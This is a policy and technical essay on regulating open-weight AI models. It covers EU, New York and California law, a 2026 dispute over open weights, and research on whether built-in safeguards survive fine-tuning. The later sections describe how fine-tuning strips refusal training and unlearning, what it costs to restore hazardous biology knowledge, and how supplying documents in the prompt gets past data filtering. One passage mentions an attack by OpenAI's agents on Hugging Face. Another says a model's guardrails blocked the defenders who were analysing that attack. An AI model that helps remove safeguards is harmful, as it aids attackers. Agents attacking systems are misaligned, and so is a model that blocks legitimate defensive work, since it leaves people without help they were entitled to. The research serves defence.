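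Relief for small developers does little to solve the problems of releasing open weights, and vice versa. Free templates or a grant would reduce EleutherAI's paperwork, but money would not let it recall a model that people have already downloaded. An exemption for open weights would save work for Alibaba, which can afford to comply, but would not help Midjourney, a small company with closed models. The EU AI Act contains both kinds of relief. SMEs get simpler forms whether or not their models are open, and providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties whatever their size, unless the model poses systemic risk.

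Large companies sometimes cite small firms' compliance costs to defend open weights in general. A rule that would bankrupt a volunteer project may be only a nuisance to Meta, so evidence about the volunteers' costs is a reason to exempt them but not Meta.

### Universities under the AI Act

Universities and non-profits usually want others to check and reuse their work, so they have a reason to publish weights even when they earn nothing from doing so. Governments that fund national models mostly publish the weights too. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift surveyed such projects and found only three that were clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam.

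The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university team can therefore build software that detects tumours and test it on stored scans without following the Act. Once the team tries the software on hospital patients, it can no longer rely on Article 2(8).

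The exemptions also end when a developer places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, so a free download may count. The Commission's general guide to product law says that non-profits can also carry out commercial activities, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. A researcher who posts weights so others can reproduce a paper has a good argument for the exemption, but a university that promotes its model to businesses has a much weaker one. If several institutions build a model together, the Commission usually treats the project's coordinator as the provider.

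The university's exemption doesn't cover a company that uses its work. If a startup turns an academic model into software for ranking job applicants, the startup has the usual duties for high-risk systems.

### What Apertus took

In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model they designed to meet the EU's transparency rules. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes Apertus a general-purpose model but leaves it below the threshold for systemic risk.

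Most of the compliance work came before training. The team removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, and applied opt-outs it found in January 2025 to pages collected in earlier years. It also removed toxic text and personal details such as email addresses. To make the model less likely to repeat copyrighted passages, the team left some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model never learned to predict every word of a passage. A developer who skipped these steps couldn't easily add them later, because removing the influence of particular documents from a finished model generally requires retraining it.

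The team published its code, data sources and intermediate versions of the model. It also wrote a summary of the training content and an account of how it follows the EU's Code of Practice. Requests to delete personal data were harder to handle because the team can't alter copies that people have already downloaded. It planned to offer a filter for the model's output and advised users to download an updated one every six months. No filter was ready when the model came out, and the team can't make anyone install one.

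The cost of this work alone does not appear to be public. The project's technical report estimates that training the larger version takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That would cost about $18 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, although the Swiss team used a public supercomputer and a different type of chip. Apertus shows that a public institution backed by a national computing centre can meet the EU's transparency rules. A university department with eight chips would have far fewer people to check data, but it would also be unlikely to train a model that needs so much checking.

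### New York's exemption and the sale of a model

New York's RAISE Act exempted universities from the start. The 2025 bill on the New York State Senate's website did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they engaged in academic research. If a model's owner transferred full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer, as Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains. In the bill's text, this transfer rule applies to any owner and determines who takes over the duties, although Mondaq describes the exemption as conditional on the university not transferring rights to a company.

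For example, if a university had sold every right in a frontier model to a startup founded by its professors, the startup would have taken on the duties. Publishing the weights under an ordinary open licence wouldn't have transferred the duties, because the university would have kept its own rights.

The final law keeps the exemption for academic research and adds one for Empire AI, a computing centre shared by New York research institutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But IRMI's detailed account of the final text doesn't mention the rule on transfers. The law requires a large frontier developer to renew its registration when ownership of a model changes, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A company that bought a finished model from an exempt university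 and did no training itself might therefore have no duties under the law. This gap is theoretical for now, because no university is known to have trained a model that large.

New York's exemption for universities doesn't cover non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI, because the state's definition of a developer includes nongovernmental organisations. California has no broad exemption for universities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Stanford takes in several billion dollars a year, much of it unrelated to AI, so if it trained a frontier model, it could count as a large frontier developer under California's $500 million revenue test, while a startup with billions from investors but little revenue might not.

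Some universities belonged to a group that campaigned against the RAISE Act, even though the bill exempted them. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, warned that companies might end research partnerships with New York universities to avoid the law. Its members include Cornell and New York University, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, though membership doesn't prove that they supported the campaign. Still, the group had a point about the exemption, which protects a university from the law's duties but can't stop a corporate partner from leaving.

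### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The argument over who pays for safety rules became a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The open-weight model came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and there were soon reports that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese models. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site summarising an Axios report, one option officials had considered was to let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Microsoft might be able to bear that risk, but a small hosting company probably couldn't. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

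On 22 July, about 200 startups in the newly formed Little Tech Association asked the administration for targeted safeguards instead of a ban. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, as well as Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a web page with the text and a longer list of names, reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. That list includes EleutherAI but not Anthropic, the Allen Institute for AI or any universities.

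The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying the highest prices for every task. It says that competition keeps prices down and lets customers avoid depending on one supplier. It admits that developers can't control weights after release, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That month's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave the signatories a good example. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but its guardrails couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them. They then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and contained the attack.

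The letter also asks for shared datasets, evaluation tools, and more computing power for startups and researchers. These would help small developers whether or not they publish weights. The letter's request to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models would help Meta as much as EleutherAI.

### Anthropic's reply

In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals and would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said was not his goal. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

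Amodei's best argument is that a capable model might help someone quickly produce a dangerous virus from easily available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case, so giving attackers and defenders the same model wouldn't make them equal. Amodei concludes that tests before release, rather than a general belief that openness is safe or dangerous, should settle whether a particular model is too risky.

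The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, according to the Manhattan Institute. Delaying an open release has some value if defenders can use those months to fix their systems. Otherwise, the delay mostly keeps a useful tool from people who follow the rules.

### Does Anthropic want its rivals to pay?

The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source". It also quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who said open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy. Anthropic does have a lot to lose from that competition, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren. The White House has also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by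 distilling Anthropic's Fable.

The charge is stronger against Anthropic's actual proposals than against a ban. Limits on chips and distillation would make it harder for Chinese companies to train the cheap models that compete with Claude. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic wants to ban what makes those models good. A testing rule would apply to Anthropic too, but Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that a large lab can pay for tests more easily than a small open-source team. A bad result would also hurt an open-weight developer more, because Anthropic could add a filter to its service and keep selling, while the other developer might have to cancel the release.

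There is also good evidence that Amodei's position isn't just commercial self-interest. A ban would have given Anthropic the most direct protection from cheap rivals, and he publicly opposed it. He has warned for years about losing control of published weights, since long before Kimi K3 threatened Anthropic's sales. He also supports industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't think AI labs alone should set the threshold.

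But Moonshot is a startup, so exempting all startups would also have exempted the model that started the dispute. Neither the letter nor Amodei's statement includes an estimate of what the tests would cost.

The other side has commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Forlini notes that some of its biggest customers are designing their own chips. Meta and Mistral build open models, Hugging Face distributes them, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon charge to run them. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese competition could push prices down. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, may have wanted to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can sell.

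Anthropic had already experienced this. In June the government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, and it switched both off worldwide because it had no practical way to block only those users. Anthropic objected that other companies' models offered much the same capability. The Next Web compares that objection to the letter's case for open weights, but also gives Anthropic's best answer, that selling access to a model it can switch off is different from giving the model away. That answer is sound, though it also suits Anthropic's business.

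Both sides therefore have a commercial interest. The evidence supports a narrower charge than the one Sacks made, which is that Anthropic's proposals would burden its open-weight competitors more than Anthropic itself. Some of that extra burden, though, comes from a real difference in risk.

### Startups that build on free weights

A startup can pay for a rule that never mentions it, as the GDPR's apparent effect on suppliers' prices suggests. A company that gives away weights has no price to raise. If testing or liability makes a release more expensive than it's worth, the company may publish a weaker model, restrict the licence or stop releasing weights. Firms that relied on them then have to find a replacement:

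added cost = tokens used × (new price − old price) + cost of switching

As an invented example, suppose a startup uses 2 billion tokens a month and pays a hosting company $0.50 per million to run an open model, or $1,000 a month. Moving to a closed model at ten times the price would add $108,000 a year, and adapting its product to the new model might cost another $50,000. The first-year total of $158,000 is higher than the €74,000 to €89,000 forecast for a well-prepared 50-person company's first year under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

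A startup wouldn't usually bear the cost all at once. Weights it has already downloaded keep working, so it can use the old model until competitors with newer ones start to take its customers. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, said that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban on Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. That might be true of some companies if the ban made it illegal to use existing copies, but it's a poor prediction of what a testing rule for new models would do. Doshi also has an interest in the outcome, and the article gives no figures to support his estimate.

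The best real example is Meta's 2024 release of Llama 3.2, under a licence that withheld the image-reading versions from companies based in the EU. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, mainly because of disputes over the use of personal data for training. A startup in Berlin couldn't build on those versions, while a competitor in Boston could download them for free, although neither had taken part in the disputes. The Berlin startup could still use another developer's model, so its loss depended on how good the alternatives were.

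American companies use open models heavily. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of requests from the United States on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. Uren takes this figure from a congressional report, which warns that it could understate total use because it excludes companies that run models on their own servers. The figure could also overstate use, since OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices. The report's case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, so small firms aren't the only ones that save money by using free weights.

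A startup is safer if it can choose among many suppliers. In late 2025, the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted around 20 labs releasing good models in the United States and around 20 in China. But many of the American labs released smaller models under stricter licences. If Alibaba or another major supplier stopped releasing open models, some startups would find a substitute and others would have to pay for a closed model.

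Companies also stop releasing weights for reasons unrelated to safety rules. They may decide that a model is valuable enough to sell, or that competitors learn too much from it. The Manhattan Institute says American releases are voluntary, one-off events, so other firms can't plan around them. It proposes protecting AI labs from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests. This would give startups more notice of what they can build on. But a lab could refuse the deal, and a model that failed its tests would stay private.

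## Which safety duties can an open-weight developer not meet?

An open-weight developer cannot meet a legal duty to monitor, block or recall downloaded copies of its model, however much it spends. It can meet most other duties, because the work comes before release or doesn't depend on controlling the copies.

| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Fully | The tests also need to cover what others could turn the model into |
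| Documentation | Fully | It describes only the developer's own version |
| Securing weights before release | Fully | The duty loses its purpose on publication |
| Staged release | Partly | The developer can widen access in steps but can't reverse the last one |
| Monitoring use | Not at all, for downloaded copies | The copies send nothing back |
| Blocking users | Not at all, for downloaded copies | The users don't need the developer's permission to run the model |
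| Incident reporting | Partly | The developer can report only what it hears about |
| Updating safeguards | Partly | The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it |
| Withdrawing a model | Not at all, for downloaded copies | Deleting the download page leaves existing copies working |

Developers that also run their own chatbot or API, as DeepSeek does, can monitor and block users there.

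### Why more money doesn't help

Suppose a developer publishes a model and also runs it as a service, which handles a share s of all use. Its staff and software catch a share m of the misuse on that service. If misuse is equally common elsewhere, the developer catches this share of the total:

misuse caught = s × m

Suppose an open-weight developer can see 25% of its model's use and catches 60% of the misuse there (invented figures). If misuse is spread evenly, it catches 15% of the total. Spending ten times as much on monitoring might raise the 60% to 95% and the total to about 24%, but no budget can take the total past 25%. The limit is probably lower, because someone planning an attack has good reason to use a private copy. A closed developer can see nearly all use of its model unless someone steals the weights, so how much misuse it catches depends mostly on how much it spends.

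A licence can forbid misuse, but to enforce it the developer has to discover the violation and sue someone who may be anonymous or abroad. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

Updates work better, at least for honest users. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website-building software Drupal, describes how its security team keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. A model developer could do the same with a safer version of its weights. Most businesses would probably install it, since the flaw endangers them too, but someone who wants the model to help with a crime would keep the old version.

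California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer that never hears of an incident hasn't missed the deadline. The state also accepts reports from members of the public, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These public reports matter more for open models, because a hospital or a hosting company may know about an incident long before the developer does.

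### What the EU's open-source exemption covers

The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from two documentation duties and from the duty to appoint a representative. The first two exemptions are in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a page with the Act's current text, and the third is in the Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same, with systemic risk |
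|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| EU representative, for developers based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Never applied | Applies |

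To qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions, a developer has to publish the model's weights along with information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required one above 700 million monthly users. Under the guidelines, a developer may still require credit or the same licence terms for later versions, and may verify users' identity for safety reasons if it doesn't discriminate unfairly.

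The exemption is based on the assumption that an open model already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is for. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright duties still apply. These can be harder to meet than the paperwork requirements. For example, the exemption wouldn't have spared the Swiss team behind Apertus the work of cleaning its training data.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because openness doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous. That justifies requiring more testing, but the exemption deals poorly with open-weight developers' limited control over their models after release. It removes paperwork that these developers could do, and it ends where the Act adds duties to track incidents and prevent misuse, which they can only partly meet. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly compensates for this. According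 to Özcan and colleagues, it allows for the difficulty of monitoring open models after release and steers their developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on them.

### SB 1047's shutdown clause

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. An early version, reproduced on the legislative tracking site LegiPlex, required this ability before training began. It exempted only models that a developer could show wouldn't come close to a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. Advocates of open models said developers of such models couldn't comply because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

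The late version of SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model's training, along with any copies and modified versions the developer controls. The definition did not cover copies on other people's computers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argues in *Guide to SB 1047* that it gave open models a special exemption, the opposite of what critics claimed. He is right about the wording of the shutdown clause.

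Other parts of the bill did apply to models outside the developer's control. The developer's safety plan had to address the risks of modified versions, and the developer remained responsible for a version that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Suppose a stranger spent $1,000 removing the safeguards from a published model and used it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. If the developer's failure to take reasonable care had materially enabled the attack, California could have fined it 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or $10 million if that compute cost $100 million, and the developer would also have owed damages.

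Lawmakers softened this during the summer of 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against harm with the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. They also added the $10 million floor, which helped people who fine-tune models but left the original developer responsible for everything below it, including nearly all the cheap modifications that a developer never learns about.

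### SB 53 and other people's modifications

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required a developer to describe how it would monitor and respond to incidents only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed that developers also disclose whether they could fully shut down a model. In its analysis, the committee exempted developers that had given up control by publishing the weights, and it would not have required any developer to build a shutdown capability.

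The enacted law contains neither passage. It has no kill-switch requirement, as Fisher Phillips notes in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, so open-weight developers don't need an exception from one. Large developers must describe how they identify and respond to serious incidents, but the law doesn't specify the response. An open-weight developer can truthfully write that it will warn users and publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, so an open-weight developer that copied a closed competitor's promise to suspend dangerous users within a day would break the law the first time it couldn't suspend one.

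Lawmakers also narrowed the list of reportable incidents. The July draft counted any unauthorised modification of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. Removing a published model's safeguards in breach of its licence might therefore have been reportable, and this could have happened many times a week. The final law counts unauthorised modification only if it leads to death or injury.

The law is less clear about models that someone else changes substantially. A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Chilson asked in *More on SB 53* whether this could include a version made by an unrelated company or an anonymous user. The original developer might not know the version exists, let alone what tests it has passed. He proposed one sentence to rule this out, but it isn't in the final text.

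Courts seem unlikely to accept his reading. The duty applies to a developer that deploys a model, and the original developer doesn't deploy someone else's version. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also finds that the law doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models. Still, the extra sentence would have been easy for lawmakers to add, and developers without large legal departments would benefit most from it.

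### An age-check law that volunteers couldn't follow

A 2025 California law raised a similar problem outside AI. The Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating system providers to ask users' ages at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some of these have no central accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code.

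After open-source groups complained, legislators revised a 2026 age-check bill. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, reports that the revision excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. The revision also clarifies that the rules don't apply to software components. Colorado took a similar approach in its age-check legislation.

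A court can easily read a licence, and the revision helps a volunteer project regardless of its size or revenue. But the licence doesn't always show who has control. A large company could publish its operating system under open terms and still run the accounts of most people who use it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, instead sets duties according to the supplier's role. It largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter rules for certain organisations that support open-source projects.

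### Should duties follow control?

Slater concludes that a developer's obligations should reflect what it actually knows and controls, and that being open isn't a reason to escape regulation altogether. Buytaert works out a similar principle for each group involved with an open model:

- The developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release.
- A download site such as Hugging Face controls its checks on uploaded files and what it tells users about a model's origin.
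- A company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, what the product logs and when a person must approve an action.
- Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need a licence, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Under this approach, the duty to monitor an open model would fall on the companies that host it or build products with it, since they can see the requests. Large models need expensive hardware, so much ordinary use probably goes through such companies. Their monitoring wouldn't cover an attacker who rents chips and runs a private copy.

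The principle shifts both responsibility and costs to companies that build on open models, and it doesn't exempt small firms. Many of these companies are startups, and one with ten employees would have to pay for logging and review that a closed supplier might otherwise have done. That may be the right result, since nobody else can do the work.

Tying duties to actual knowledge also gives a developer a reason not to investigate. If it never checks how easily people can remove its safeguards, it can say it didn't know they were easy to remove. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would have avoided this by holding developers responsible for what a careful developer would have found out.

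### The decision to publish

Critics of open release reply that the developer had full control and chose to give it up by publishing the weights, which puts it in a different position from a company that never had control. Mowshowitz points out that an open model can be unsafe partly because its developer can't shut down every copy. Buytaert largely accepts this and calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release.

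A simple model shows why it may justify harder tests. Let p be the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability, h the harm it causes each month, and t the number of months before the harm stops:

expected harm = p × h × t

As an invented example, suppose a closed developer blocks the problem after half a month, while an open model stays in use for 24 months. The open developer's expected harm is then 48 times as high, and its tests would have to be 48 times less likely to miss the danger to compensate. The ratio depends heavily on what other models are available. If another developer would have published an equally capable model three months later, the first release adds only three months of harm and the ratio falls to six. The formula also leaves out the benefits of openness, such as outside researchers finding flaws sooner.

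The objection is convincing about testing, but it doesn't make a monitoring duty any more feasible. A law that required an open-weight developer to monitor every copy would in effect ban the release of weights. The better rule is to drop the impossible duties and require more before publication. For example, the developer could fine-tune its own model to remove the safeguards, then test what it can do without them. An open-weight developer would then pay more for testing than a closed one, so part of the feasibility problem would become a matter of cost, which public funding can cover for a small lab.

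### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also learn about a model's risks before it gives up control of the weights. OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. Today a developer might first send a model to outside testers, then offer it through an API for a few months, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Under SB 53, giving a model to others mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer can have it tested before the transparency report is due.

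The EU's open-source exemption may discourage developers from offering a model through an API before releasing its weights. The Commission treats a model as being on the market once it is available through an API, and a model whose weights aren't yet public isn't open source. A small European lab that spent three months in the API stage would apparently have to provide the full documentation for that period, while a lab that published its weights on the first day would need only the copyright policy and the training summary. A research-only stage has the same drawback. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the exemption to a short trial period before a planned open release.

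Proposals for deciding when to publish a model differ mainly in who has to prove what. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and would make more capable models more widely available only when there is credible evidence that their risks are manageable. They point out that, without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The mandatory tests that Amodei proposes would also take place before release.

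Buytaert would allow publication by default. He accepts requiring developers to test their models, but would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached that level, though he thought one eventually would.

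Buytaert's rule requires the government to find the evidence that would justify a ban, but his second condition may be too strict. When several countries have developers at about the same level, a government can almost never show that blocking one release would keep a dangerous ability out of reach for long. Yet even a short delay can help defenders. The approach that Özcan and colleagues prefer puts the burden of proof on developers, so a small lab that can't afford to prove its model safe can't publish it, even if the model is harmless. Publicly funded screening tests would allow a compromise, in which developers would have to prove a model safe only if it showed dangerous abilities.

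## Can safeguards in open weights survive fine-tuning?

A developer that can't monitor or recall downloaded copies can still try to build safety into the weights themselves. Most such safeguards disappear after a little fine-tuning. The best results so far come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. No known method would stop someone with enough data, computing power and skill.

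### What a safeguard has to achieve

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical goal of tamper resistance is therefore to make restoring a dangerous ability expensive and difficult. A safeguard also has to preserve useful abilities. Removing all biology knowledge from a model would prevent it from helping anyone design a pathogen, but also from helping a medical student.

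*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a formal measure. An attacker fine-tunes the model on a chosen dataset, and τ is the number of training steps until the model's average error on that data falls to a set level, ε:

τ = the smallest t for which average error after t steps ≤ ε

A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after the model has processed a batch of text. A higher τ means a more resistant model, and τ is infinite if the attack never reaches ε. The definition can also exclude attacks that ruin the model's general usefulness. But each τ describes only one kind of attack, so a model that resists one set of training data or one learning rate may fail quickly against another.

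Nor do steps measure everything an attacker has to pay for:

cost of restoring an ability = computing + data + expert time

Only the first attacker has to pay to defeat a safeguard, because they can then post the modified weights online for anyone to download for free. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to defeat may deter most individuals, but it gives little protection once one well-funded group has defeated it and shared the weights.

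### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training, the most familiar safeguard, trains a model after pretraining to decline dangerous requests. This changes the model's behavior but leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can reverse the change with modest further training, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. A company can also weaken refusals by accident when it adapts a model to its own data.

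Unlearning is meant to make knowledge unusable in a finished model. In one technique, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics while leaving its processing of harmless ones unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found that this worked about as well as filtering when they only asked the model questions. But fine-tuning soon undid the effect, even when the text was unrelated to biology.

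*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduces TAR, a training method meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. TAR simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then measures how much of the dangerous ability returns. It adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will recover less, while further training protects the model's useful abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and that the model kept its harmless abilities.

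Outside researchers were more sceptical of TAR. Qi and colleagues (2025) re-examined it and another safeguard in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and warned that tests can easily make such defences look more durable than they are. O'Brien and colleagues cite this work and another study as evidence that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because of these problems and partly because it takes a lot of computing and is hard to tune.

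The same thing has happened to other methods. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent testers usually break the best defences within several hundred steps. Developers may try fewer attacks than a determined opponent would. Earlier studies also differed in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to make results comparable by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

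### Keeping dangerous text out of the training data

Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training, so an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of recovering something it has already learned.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Software searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged any that contained at least two, which came to 8.4% of pretraining documents. In the strictest version, the researchers left out every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents from the last part of training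 and returned the harmless ones.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the standard test right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not make them noticeably worse at subjects outside biology.

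The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed topics. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

Requiring 10,000 steps is still a weak barrier because running them takes little computing. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

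Attackers may find data harder to get than chips. Making the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good fine-tuning material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the stand-in data used in their experiment. This is a promising argument for filtering, but the experiment didn't test it because the researchers already had the data.

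There are other reasons for caution. The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were tested on answering questions, not on planning laboratory work. A better attack might also have succeeded sooner. Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge, such as the precise facts needed to explain how to modify a virus, but not for general behaviour such as writing abusive text, which requires no rare information.

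A stronger model might also relearn missing facts faster, because it can connect them to more of what it already knows. This is one reason to take seriously the claim in the title of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, since a model that lacks certain information won't necessarily be slow to learn it.

### How thorough does a filter have to be?

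Removing only some of the dangerous material from training data may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, it reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without this reduction in biology data. The two did about equally well in biology. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a model can learn a subject from half the usual amount of text.

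Anthropic got a modest result from a filter that scored each document for harmfulness. The filtered model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing would give 25%. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

A filter that catches nearly all harmful text also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the harmful documents but removed over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was harmful. This loss may not matter much for a general chatbot, but it could for a model for vaccine researchers. More precise filters might reduce the loss, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines one approach, which filters individual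 tokens instead of whole documents.

### What if the missing knowledge is in the prompt?

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when given a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and, for each one, gave the models the abstract of a paper that answered it. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complemented filtering, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and fine-tuned the model.

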